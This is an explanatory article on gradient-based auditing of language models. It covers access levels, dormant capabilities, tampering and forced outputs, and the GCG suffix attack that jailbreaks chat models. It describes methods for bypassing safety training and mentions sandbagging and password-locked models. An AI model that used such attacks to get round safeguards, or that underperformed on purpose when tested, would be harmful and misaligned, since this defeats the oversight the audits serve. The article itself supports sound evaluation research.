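# Gradient-based adversarial testing and the search for hidden harmful capabilities inside AI models

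## What an auditor can do with a model's weights and activations

Gradient-based adversarial testing is a way of looking for failures in an AI model. The tester picks a behaviour, calculates how the numbers inside the model would have to change to make that behaviour more likely, and then changes some of them. This method is one branch of AI auditing, which uses structured tests to find out what risks a model carries. In the simplest audits of language models, the tester types prompts and reads the answers. A tester who also has access to the model's weights and activations can do much more, including searching for abilities that never appear in the answers.

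A language model is a large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same regardless of the prompt. Running the model on a prompt produces temporary numbers called activations, which differ from one prompt to the next.

### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a small one is the easiest to follow. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained one with about 10.6 million weights to do sums. It has the same basic parts as the large commercial models. Suppose someone gives it the prompt "128+367=".

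The model splits the text into tokens. Here every character is a token, so the prompt has eight; large models mostly use fragments of words. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of 384 numbers, in a table and adds information about the token's position to it. These eight lists are the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.

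Six layers follow. Each contains an attention block, which moves information between positions (this is how the digits of 367 can affect what happens at the "="), and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at one layer as a plain sum:

new *h* = old *h* + attention output + feed-forward output

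where *h* is the residual stream at one position and every term is a vector of the same length. After the last layer, the model takes *h* at the final position, normalises it (LN), and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix *W*. That gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*(next token) = softmax(*W* · LN(*h*))

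The correct next token here is "4". The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the "9" and the "5". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes GPT-type models the same way, as a series of additions to the residual stream followed by one readout. For this prompt, the small model's stream holds 8 × 384 = 3,072 numbers at each layer, none of which are visible to someone who can only type prompts and read outputs.

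### Losses and gradients

A loss is a single number that measures how far the model is from producing a chosen output. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that output, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) also uses it. If the model gives "4", "9" and "5" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, the whole output has probability 0.36 and the loss is −ln 0.36, about 1.02. If the model gave the whole output a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

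The chosen output in the formula doesn't have to be correct, so an auditor can use any text. For example, if a model has instructions to reply only in English, the auditor can set the target to "Bonjour". The loss then falls as this French reply becomes more likely, so the auditor can test whether the model could ever break its instruction by trying to minimise the loss.

The gradient measures how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes when some other number changes slightly. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes gradients as the sensitivity of outputs to changes in inputs or parameters. To compute them, software runs the model forward, computes the loss, then does a backward pass, working from the loss towards the input and applying the chain rule of calculus at each step.

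The backward pass is easier to follow if we shrink the transformer to a chain of single numbers. The embedding is *x* = 2. A weight *w* = 0.5 turns it into an activation *h* = *w* × *x* = 1. A second weight *v* = −1 turns that into a logit *z* = *v* × *h* = −1. The target's probability is then 0.27, and the loss is 1.31.

| Number | Value | Gradient of the loss | How the backward pass gets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
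| Logit *z* | −1 | −0.73 | probability minus 1 |
| Weight *v* | −1 | −0.73 | *h* × (−0.73) |
| Activation *h* | 1 | 0.73 | *v* × (−0.73) |
| Weight *w* | 0.5 | 1.46 | *x* × 0.73 |
| Embedding *x* | 2 | 0.37 | *w* × 0.73 |

The gradients for *w* and *x* both reuse the 0.73 already computed for *h*. One backward pass therefore gives the gradients with respect to the weights, the activations and the embeddings. The auditor can choose which of these to adjust, whereas ordinary training adjusts only the weights.

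In the toy chain, lowering *x*, *h* or *w* to zero raises the probability of the target from 0.27 to 0.5 in every case, but the three changes mean different things. Changing *w* is fine-tuning, and it changes the model's behaviour on all prompts. Changing *h* affects a single run and leaves the weights alone. Changing *x* also leaves the weights alone, but the new value may not match any token in the table, in which case no user could type it. An auditor who wants a real prompt has to use the gradient with respect to the embedding to choose which tokens to swap (an input-space attack). An auditor who doesn't need a real prompt can adjust the embedding or the activation directly (a latent attack).

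### Levels of access

Which of these an auditor can do depends on what the developer hands over. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing and added two of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". They also listed the tests that each level allows:

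| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test sets; hand-written attacks; attacks built on another model and tried on this one; automated searches that use no gradients |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as output probabilities | All of the above, and searches guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model indirectly, but not to copy its weights | All of the above, and gradient-based attacks, hybrids of several attacks, latent attacks, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
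| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | The same tests, with the weights free to copy |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, internal test results | Reviews of data, methods and code; tests that fill gaps in the developer's own |

The last row is independent of the others, because an auditor may have the training data but no means of running the model, or the reverse. Among the other rows, the biggest difference is between grey-box and de facto white-box access, because every test that needs a gradient requires at least de facto white-box access. Casper and colleagues argue that serious audits need that level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators still had only public-level access in January 2026.

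De facto white-box access allows every test that full white-box access does, but auditors cannot copy the weights. Casper and colleagues describe two ways a developer could provide it. The developer could offer a programming interface that runs the auditor's code on the developer's own servers. Alternatively, auditors could write their tests using a mock model and mock data, to which they have full access, then submit the tests to run on the real model and data. Even without the weight file, someone might be able to reconstruct the weights from intermediate quantities, such as the products of weights and the activations that feed into them. Casper and colleagues treat the design of an interface that is both flexible and safe as an open research problem.

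Other papers draw the lines between access levels differently, and the meaning of "grey-box" varies most. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and fine-tuning with a custom loss function as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. It also classes access to a model's written reasoning as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues class it as black-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but no access to model internals. Readers therefore learn little from the label "grey-box" unless the audit report also lists what the auditor had.

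### Dormant capabilities

A dormant capability is something a model can do that does not appear in its ordinary outputs. It can become hidden in four ways.

The most familiar is refusal. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and the skill stays where it was. Refusals are usually easy to recognise, because the output is an explicit no. An auditor can often get round them with no internal access if the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, one that never had the training to refuse. (A separate filter on inputs or outputs can also block an answer. That is a fact about the product, and the model behind the filter may have answered in full.)

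Incomplete unlearning is harder to spot. The developer has trained the model to forget something, and the model now gives wrong or empty answers on the subject, but the training has only suppressed the knowledge. Casper and colleagues point to harmful abilities that developers had tried to remove by fine-tuning but that came back under adversarial prompts or after more fine-tuning on a few examples.

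Someone can also hide a capability behind a trigger, a feature of the input that activates it. Researchers build models with such triggers to test their methods. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models that show certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model.

The fourth cause is deliberate withholding, or sandbagging, in which the model performs below its real level in an evaluation. Sandbagging depends on whether the model treats the situation as a test. It need not involve a particular string, as a trigger does, so an auditor cannot search for it like a password. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reading the model's written reasoning can help distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a true limit, though this depends on the reasoning reflecting what the model is doing.

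When a capability is absent rather than latent, the model has nothing stored for a prompt or small internal change to release, and the only way to get the capability is to train it in. But Donoway and colleagues point out that the two cases may be indistinguishable to anyone who compares only demonstrated behaviour. For example, guessing on a four-option test gives a score of 25 per cent. An ignorant model would get that score, and so might a model after unlearning, a password-locked model without its password, or a model that is sandbagging. Failing to find a capability for a long time doesn't show that it is absent either. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have sometimes brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release.

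### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation brings out a capability that a model already has, while teaching gives it one that it lacks. Arithmetic provides a harmless example of both.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested a large OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, on a set of arithmetic word problems called MultiArith. The model got 17.7 per cent right when asked directly. When its answer was started with "Let's think step by step", it wrote out its working and got 78.7 per cent. The weights were the same in both runs and the five added words teach no arithmetic, so the model must already have had the ability. The direct prompt had failed to elicit it, even though nobody had hidden it. Irrelevant openings did not help ("Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5 per cent), so adding just any text was not enough. With GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, the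 step-by-step prompt moved the score from 3.2 to 2.2 per cent. This is consistent with GPT-2 lacking the ability, though one failed prompt cannot prove that it does.

The experiment would be hard to repeat on current models. According to *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), training data now contain so many worked solutions that models write out steps unprompted. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the study's 36 models gained 2.7 points from step-by-step prompting compared with when it was asked to answer directly, and 16.0 points compared with when it was forced to. The apparent amount of dormant capability therefore depends on which answers are used as the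 baseline.

The small model from the start of this section is a clean case of teaching, because Lee and colleagues began with random weights and there was no existing ability to elicit. On sums in the usual format, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85 per cent even with 10,000 examples. The first digit of the answer depends on all the digits of both numbers, so it is hard to learn to write first. When the examples spelled out every intermediate step, the model learned three-digit addition perfectly from 1,000 of them. It still did badly on numbers longer than those it had trained on.

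Comparing a thousand worked examples with one short sentence is crude, partly because the tasks differ. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure, excess description length, for cases where both models are fine-tuned. For each training example, take the model's loss just before it trains on that example, subtract the finished model's average loss on fresh examples, and add up the differences. Suppose the finished model's average loss is 1 bit. If the losses over ten examples are 5 followed by nine 1s, the total is 4 bits, all from the first example. If they are 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, the total is 20 bits. The first pattern suggests elicitation and the second suggests teaching. They illustrate the first with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies. A model that can already give either reply needs only one example to show which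 is wanted.

*Bits That Count*, which tested arithmetic among other tasks, reports that eliciting a latent capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to comparable performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it.

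This matters for audits because fine-tuning can either elicit a capability the model already has or create a new one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists fine-tuning and prompting as the two common ways to elicit capabilities, and notes that fine-tuning can adjust any part of a model, including an internal layer. But *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a better score after training does not show whether the capability is new. Fine-tuning can also do some of both. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained GPT models that were poor at arithmetic, and the models reached reasonable performance on some basic operations after a small number of examples, apparently in part by using skills from pretraining. An auditor who finds a dangerous skill after fine-tuning a model needs to report how much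 data it took, and ideally how a model known to lack the skill responds to the same data.

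## The argument that internal access makes testing stronger

Casper and colleagues make the general case for white-box audits, and Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, extend it to tests that modify the model. Their case rests on four premises:

1. A finite set of prompts gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.
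2. Gradients guide a search better than trial and error does.
3. Some failures are easier to reach through activations, where the model represents concepts more abstractly, than through text.
4. A model that withstands perturbations stronger than any prompt can produce will probably withstand prompts too.

Premise 4 carries most of the weight, because it would let an auditor conclude something from an attack that fails.

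### What a finite set of prompts can show

Suppose an auditor tries 10,000 prompts and the worst reply scores 3 on a ten-point scale of harm. The model's worst possible reply could still score anywhere from 3 to 10. The auditor can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. Che and colleagues note that such strings vastly outnumber the particles in the known universe.

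Random sampling helps only a little, because attackers choose their prompts. If the auditor draws the 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary traffic and sees no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in that traffic is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that fails whenever someone types a planted password could still pass this test, because the password is unlikely to appear in the sample.

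According to Casper and colleagues, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. They think that studying a model's internal mechanisms could provide a different kind of evidence. Take an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Prompts may or may not turn up examples. But if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model would have nothing to base the pandering on. (In practice, a classifier that fails may just be a bad classifier.)

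The lower-bound problem also applies to white-box attacks. An auditor who runs 50 gradient searches over activations and finds nothing has shown only that 50 searches failed. Premise 1 is therefore true, but by itself it gives no reason to prefer internal access.

### Gradients as a guide

A tester using trial and error would have to slightly change each of the 3,072 residual-stream numbers at one layer of the small arithmetic model, one at a time, and run the model after each change to see how it affects the loss. One backward pass computes all 3,072 effects with roughly as much computation as two or three runs. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect versions of white-box ones, because the attacker either estimates the gradient from many queries or computes it on an open model and tries the resulting attack on the closed one.

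The premise is well founded for image models, because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Text is harder because no token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the tester has to use the gradient to choose possible swaps and then try them out. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a gradient-guided prompt attack called GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes but only 10 to 50 backward passes. Attacks on embeddings and activations took 600 forward passes and 600 backward passes.

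Casper and colleagues concede that some gradient-free methods, including evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning and people writing prompts by hand, are competitive on language models. But they argue that gradient searches find different failures, often triggered by gibberish-looking strings that no person would think to try.

Gradients can also fail to help. *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection* describes small networks trained to recognise 16 secret strings. The experimenters struggled to extract the strings using several searches over inputs, including gradient ascent, each with less compute than brute force would need. A plausible reason is that when a network responds only to an exact match, correcting one character of a wrong guess barely changes the loss, so the gradient gives no useful direction.

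### Concepts inside the model

A model might reply in English unless the prompt contains a ten-token password, which makes it reply in French. An auditor searching over prompts would have about 10⁴⁷ possible passwords to consider. But the model presumably computes an internal signal that switches the language after it processes the password. A latent attack, which changes the model's activations directly, only has to produce that signal, and the auditor can look for it by following the gradient of the loss on the target output "Bonjour".

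Casper and colleagues expect latent attacks to help with backdoors, deception and other failures that are hard to trigger from the input. Latent attacks also take less compute, because the backward pass can stop at the layer under attack.

However, a latent attack might also get "Bonjour" out of an ordinary bilingual model that has no password. Success shows at most that the model can write French, not that any prompt would make it do so in use. Premise 3 is therefore more convincing for finding capabilities than for finding the conditions that trigger them.

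### From a lower bound to an upper estimate

Premise 4 is based on an idea from engineering. Engineers often design a building to bear several times the greatest load they expect it to carry, a multiple called the safety factor. The talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* gives a factor of five as an example and compares the extra load to small perturbations of a model's activations and weights. If the model behaves safely under those perturbations, the reasoning goes, it should also behave safely under prompts.

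In its ideal form, the reasoning is a simple inequality:

worst behaviour under any prompt ≤ worst behaviour under any allowed perturbation

If the allowed perturbations can reproduce the effect of every prompt, the worst perturbation gives an upper bound on what any prompt can elicit. Suppose the best prompt attack found gets a model to answer 30 per cent of a set of hazardous questions, and the worst allowed perturbation gets it to answer 60 per cent. The true worst case for prompts then lies between 30 and 60 per cent.

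Both parts of this argument can fail in practice. Swapping one token for another changes an embedding, so an attack that can change every embedding by any amount covers all prompts of the same length. But an attack that strong can force almost any output, so every model fails it. Auditors therefore limit the perturbation's size or position, which means some prompts may have effects it can't reproduce. A long prompt adds thousands of positions and changes the activations at every layer, while a small perturbation at layer 5 changes much less.

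Gradient descent also finds a good perturbation, but not necessarily the best one. If the true worst case is 50 per cent for prompts and 80 per cent for perturbations, but the search over perturbations only reaches 40 per cent, the supposed ceiling is below the real risk from prompts.

Che and colleagues report a mild case in which prompting beat tampering. Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 70 per cent on a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology. The best prompt attack raised its score to 75 per cent, and the best tampering attack to only 71. The model had not been trained to hide its knowledge of biology, so the attacks had little to bring out. On models with suppressed knowledge, fine-tuning usually did at least as well as prompting, but all of those models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Premise 4 is therefore an empirical conjecture that could fail for another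 model or another kind of prompt attack. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, still recommends that cautious evaluators use fine-tuning attacks, even for closed models, to estimate conservatively what prompts could do.

The main weakness of the engineering analogy is that prompts and perturbations have no common scale. We can infer that a beam that holds 50 tonnes will also hold 10 because both loads are measured in the same unit, but nobody can say that a given perturbation is five times as strong as the strongest prompt.

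Open-weight models don't need premise 4. Anyone can download and modify them, so a successful tampering attack is itself a realistic threat.

### Forced outputs

The main objection to this approach is that a strong enough perturbation can force a model to output almost anything. Since the auditor chooses the target text, the information in a successful output may have come from the auditor rather than the model.

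Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, found that changing the activations of a few tokens could dictate up to 1,000 of the tokens that followed, and that this number grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations were attacked. In the experiments described in the conference version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), Fort picked a random context and a random string of target tokens, added a perturbation just after the embedding layer, and optimised it with 300 steps of gradient descent. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, perturbing one token's embedding could dictate about 120 output tokens, the length at which the success rate fell to 50 per cent. Because the targets were random, the model could not have learned them in training.

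In another demonstration, changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in one embedding made a model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". That answer doesn't reveal a hidden belief about arithmetic.

Counting bits helps explain this amount of control. An embedding of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes about 15.6 bits. If every bit were usable, one embedding could fix some 2,100 output tokens. The real figure is much lower. Across one family of models, Fort found that controlling one bit of output took roughly 15 to 25 bits of perturbation. Prompts can also force outputs, but less easily. In a model with 70 million weights, forcing one output token took about eight chosen input tokens, while a single perturbed embedding could force 24 output tokens.

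Even a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing, can be made to output a correct answer. One example is a network with 384 numbers in its residual stream at each position, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and an unembedding matrix *W* filled with random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. A tester can prompt it for the capital of France and replace the final residual stream with the row of *W* for "Paris". The logit for "Paris" is then the dot product of that row with itself, about 384. Every other logit is the dot product of two unrelated random rows. These logits are typically within 20 of zero, and the largest is around 80, so the network outputs "Paris" with near certainty.

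Random networks can do more than this with more training. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* reports that transformers with random internal weights could perform algorithmic tasks after only their embedding layers were trained.

A theoretical result points in the same direction. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that many standard components of modern networks are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. These inputs are continuous vectors, and typed prompts can produce only some of them. Still, an auditor who can perturb activations learns very little from finding that an output is reachable.

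Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, show how this can mislead an audit. They used soft tokens, which are optimised vectors added to the prompt that need not match any real token. One soft token could make a model output a string of 150 random characters. They then tried to extract facts about fictional authors from several versions of Llama 2. This took an average of 2.95 soft tokens for a version trained on the facts, between 3.06 and 3.40 for versions that had unlearned them, and 3.07 for a version never trained on them. The differences were not statistically significant. An auditor who tested only the unlearned models would have concluded that the facts were still there, even though the attack could extract them just as easily from a model that never had them.

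### Separating elicitation from forcing

One reply is to limit the size of the perturbation, as Che and colleagues do for their attacks on embeddings and activations. In the random network, an auditor limited to adding a vector a tenth as long as the residual stream can raise the logit for "Paris" by about 38, which is usually not enough to beat the highest of the other 49,999 logits. But a small change at an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones. There is also no agreed way to choose the limit, and a test with too tight a limit will miss real capabilities.

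*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes counting soft tokens instead. The fewer a model needs to reach a given performance on a task, the more accessible the behaviour, and a behaviour that needs only one is "trivially accessible". But Chen and colleagues could make a model output random characters with one soft token, so the count means little when the target is a single text. It is more informative when the same soft tokens have to work across a whole task.

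A stronger reply is to require one perturbation to work on many questions. Fort's own results show why this makes forcing harder. Perturbing one embedding could force 124 tokens in one context, but only 71 in each of two contexts, 34 in each of four and 17 in each of eight. The total stayed between 124 and 141, which suggests that a perturbation can force a roughly fixed number of tokens, divided among the contexts.

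Using many questions is not enough to rule out stored answers, though, because a multiple-choice answer with four options takes only two bits. On a rough extrapolation, the same budget could store more than 900 answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation for ordinary prompts, in which an optimised prompt of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits. In an earlier study, such a prompt raised a model's score to nearly 55 per cent on a test of just under 1,300 questions. Storing that many correct answers would take about 1,430 bits.

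The questions must also be new to the optimiser. The prompt in that study could have held the answers, but its makers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, whose answers contain at most 20 bits of information. Feng and colleagues show that answers can also get into a prompt through the model used to optimise it. They trained a small model until it had memorised the test, optimised a prompt on that model using seven questions, and then gave the prompt to the original model, whose score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They interpret this as the prompt injecting knowledge, although it may also have helped the original model use knowledge it already had.

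Questions can also share patterns that have nothing to do with the facts. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model called Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 questions about invented authors. The model predates the invention of these authors, so it could not have known about them, yet its accuracy improved on questions about authors outside the training set. Testers can control for this by running the same attack on a model known to lack the capability and measuring how much that model improves.

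To see how these checks work together, suppose a developer taught one model the timetable of a fictional railway and then suppressed that knowledge, while a second model never saw the timetable. The auditor has 220 four-option questions about it and keeps 200 of them out of the optimisation, with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D.

| Test | Suppressed model | Control model |
| --- | --- | --- |
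| Held-out questions, no attack | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Attack on one question whose answer is C: that question | Correct | Correct |
| Same attack, held-out questions | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| One attack optimised on 20 questions: those 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Same attack, held-out questions | 150 of 200 | 70 of 200 |

The attack on one question trained both models to answer C, which is right for a quarter of the held-out questions. The perfect scores on the 20 training questions are no better as evidence, because the optimiser had those answers, which amount to only 40 bits. It did not have the answers to the other 200 questions, which would take 400 bits to write down.

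The control still got 70 right. Guessing gives about 50, plus or minus 6, so the attack must have picked up some pattern in the questions (perhaps the correct option is often the longest). Without the control, an auditor might have counted all of the suppressed model's improvement as recovered knowledge. The 80-question gap between the two models is much better evidence that the suppressed model still contains information about the timetable.

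Che and colleagues require each attack to work on any question in the subject, to rule out forced answers. Good controls are harder to obtain. An experimenter can train a small model without the relevant facts, but for a frontier model this would require repeating an enormous training run without some of the data. An older or smaller model is a poor substitute, because it may respond differently to the same attack for reasons unrelated to whether it lacks those facts. Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators at least disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack could have put into the model.

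### Activations that no prompt would produce

Another objection is that the capability, though real, may not matter. Fort points out that perturbed activations don't correspond to anything the model saw in training. If no prompt can produce them, a failure that depends on them may never happen in use. A developer who had to fix every such failure might spend a lot of effort on harmless ones, or withhold a model that was safe to release.

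This is less reassuring for some systems. Fort notes that certain models insert encoded images or retrieved documents directly among the activations, so someone who controls the image or the document database can reach activations that no text would produce. If a model's weights are open, anyone can perturb its activations however they like.

For a closed model that accepts only text, the argument for these tests is again the safety factor. Engineers test a building for five times the maximum load they expect it to carry because its true limits are uncertain. Passing such a test is therefore reassuring. When a model fails, the auditor can investigate further, for example by searching for a prompt that has the same effect, but the failure alone doesn't show that such a prompt exists. If every available model fails, as every unlearned model did under at least one of Che and colleagues' attacks,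 pass-or-fail results can't show which closed models are safer, so the auditor has to compare how large a perturbation each model withstands.

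## Tests that optimise the prompt with gradients

When an auditor finds a prompt that makes a model misbehave, nobody can object that the model's activations were unrealistic, because anyone could type the same prompt. But gradients are poorly suited to finding such prompts, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and the smallest possible change to a prompt is swapping one token for another.

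### From images to text

Gradient attacks began with image classifiers, where small changes are easy to make. The fast gradient sign method, published in 2015, computes the gradient of a score with respect to every pixel, then moves each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, write it in one line:

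new *x* = *x* + ε × sign(gradient)

Projected gradient descent takes several steps like this, keeping the image close to the original throughout. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that such algorithms, which need little computation, broke defences for image models far more effectively than any person could. Researchers then tried to repeat this success on language models, but their attacks were slow, needed a lot of computation and were often worse than a skilled person's.

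A search over text has to swap whole tokens. With 20 adjustable tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are a million possible single swaps, and the only sure way to find each one's effect is to run the model.

There are two ways round this. One keeps real tokens in the prompt at all times and uses the gradient to shortlist promising swaps. The other, continuous relaxation, lets each position hold a blend of tokens during the search and settles on a single token later. (An auditor who leaves the blend as it is has made a latent attack.)

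HotFlip used gradients to shortlist possible text swaps in 2017, and AutoPrompt applied the idea to language-model prompts in 2020. This work did not lead to reliable attacks on chat models with safety training until *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GCG adds a string of adjustable tokens, usually a suffix, to the user's request. The tester chooses a target text, and the loss is the negative log-probability of that text:

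loss = −log *p*(target | request + suffix)

For the model with instructions to reply only in English, the target could be "Bonjour". The search then goes as follows:

1. Fill the suffix with placeholder tokens, run the model forward and compute the loss.
2. Run a backward pass to get the gradient at each position in the suffix.
3. For each position, use the gradient to predict how every token in the vocabulary would change the loss if it stood there, and shortlist the 256 with the largest predicted falls.
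4. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlists. Each one changes a single position.
5. Run the model on all 512 altered prompts and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.
6. Return to step 2, for 500 rounds in all.

With 20 positions, the shortlists contain 5,120 of the million possible swaps, and GCG tests about a tenth of the shortlisted swaps in each round. A full run takes 500 backward passes and 256,000 forward passes. Che and colleagues allowed GCG at most a tenth of these passes, so their results are weak evidence of what a full-length search would find.

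AutoPrompt works almost the same way as GCG, except that it picks one position first and tests swaps only there, while GCG compares swaps across all positions. This small change made a large difference when Zou and colleagues used both methods, with the same number of forward passes, to try to make a model output an exact string. GCG succeeded on 88 per cent of strings with Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, and AutoPrompt on 25 per cent. On Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, the figures were 57 and 3 per cent.

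Testing whether a model will reproduce a string supplied by the tester mostly measures control over the output, for the reasons that apply to Fort's random targets. Zou and colleagues therefore also tested whether a suffix could make models comply with harmful requests. Their target was only the opening of a reply, a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. They didn't use a full answer because a request has many possible answers, and an answer to one request is no use for another. Targeting only the first word would also be risky, because a suffix could get the model to start agreeably by changing the subject to a joke, and the model would then not answer the request.

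They then looked for one suffix that would work on 25 requests at once, adding each request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On 100 other requests, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 84 per cent on Llama 2. Success on requests that the search had not used is much better evidence of elicitation than the results on exact strings.

Suffixes optimised on open models sometimes worked on closed ones too. At least one of several suffixes worked on 86.6 per cent of 388 requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 2.1 per cent of those to Claude 2. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of an optimisation run and then began to fall, although the loss on the open models kept improving. This suggests that the suffix was overfitting to the open models.

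### One swap in numbers

Step 3 uses a first-order estimate, which treats the loss as a straight slope. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, derive it from a Taylor expansion around the current token's embedding:

predicted change in loss = gradient · (new embedding − current embedding)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. In practice, GCG takes the gradient with respect to a "one-hot" vector, a list with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Each entry in that gradient is the dot product of the embedding gradient and one token's embedding. This leaves out the current token's embedding, which would contribute the same amount to every candidate's score at that position, so the ranking does not change.

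Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. The current token is at (0, 0), the loss on "Bonjour" is 4.0 and the gradient is (−2, 1). There are three candidates:

| Candidate | Embedding | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Loss after a forward pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | −2 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| B | (0, 1) | +1 | 5.0 | Not run |
| C | (1, −1) | −3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |

The prediction for C is (−2 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −3, which would make C the best choice on the estimates alone. But the forward passes show that A is better, so GCG puts A in the prompt.

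The gradient correctly indicated that A and C would both lower the loss, but it gave the wrong amounts and the wrong order. It measures the slope at (0, 0), and both tokens are some distance away, where the slope may be different. First-order estimates are therefore good enough for making a shortlist but not for choosing from it. They can also exclude a good token. If B's real loss were 2.9, GCG would never compute it, because B would not be on the shortlist.

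Xu and colleagues point out that the estimate favours tokens far from the current one, because it multiplies the slope by the length of the step. Their method first keeps the candidates whose direction is closest to downhill, then considers the size of the step. That would not correct the estimate here, because C is farther away than A and its direction is also closer to downhill (the cosines of the angles are 0.95 for C and 0.89 for A). The tester would still need the forward passes.

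An experiment by Ciosek and colleagues shows how much GCG relies on forward passes to choose among candidate prompts. They replaced exact gradients with rough predictions from a linear regression on the model's hidden states, which avoids the backward pass. GCG did about as well with the predicted gradients as with the real ones. Attacks that step directly through embedding space, without using forward passes to choose among candidates, did much worse with the predicted gradients. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of a ten-step attack of this kind fell from 35.6 to 3.9 per cent.

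### Blends of tokens

Continuous relaxation replaces the one-hot vector with a set of weights that add up to one. If a position is 50 per cent A and 50 per cent C, its embedding is the average of the two, (1, −0.5). The weights can change by any amount, so ordinary gradient descent works on them.

The search must eventually choose real tokens, but no token has the embedding (1, −0.5). If the loss at that point were 2.0, rounding to A would raise it to 3.1 and undo much of the progress. Zou and colleagues tested two early relaxation methods, PEZ and GBDA, and neither produced an exact string on either model.

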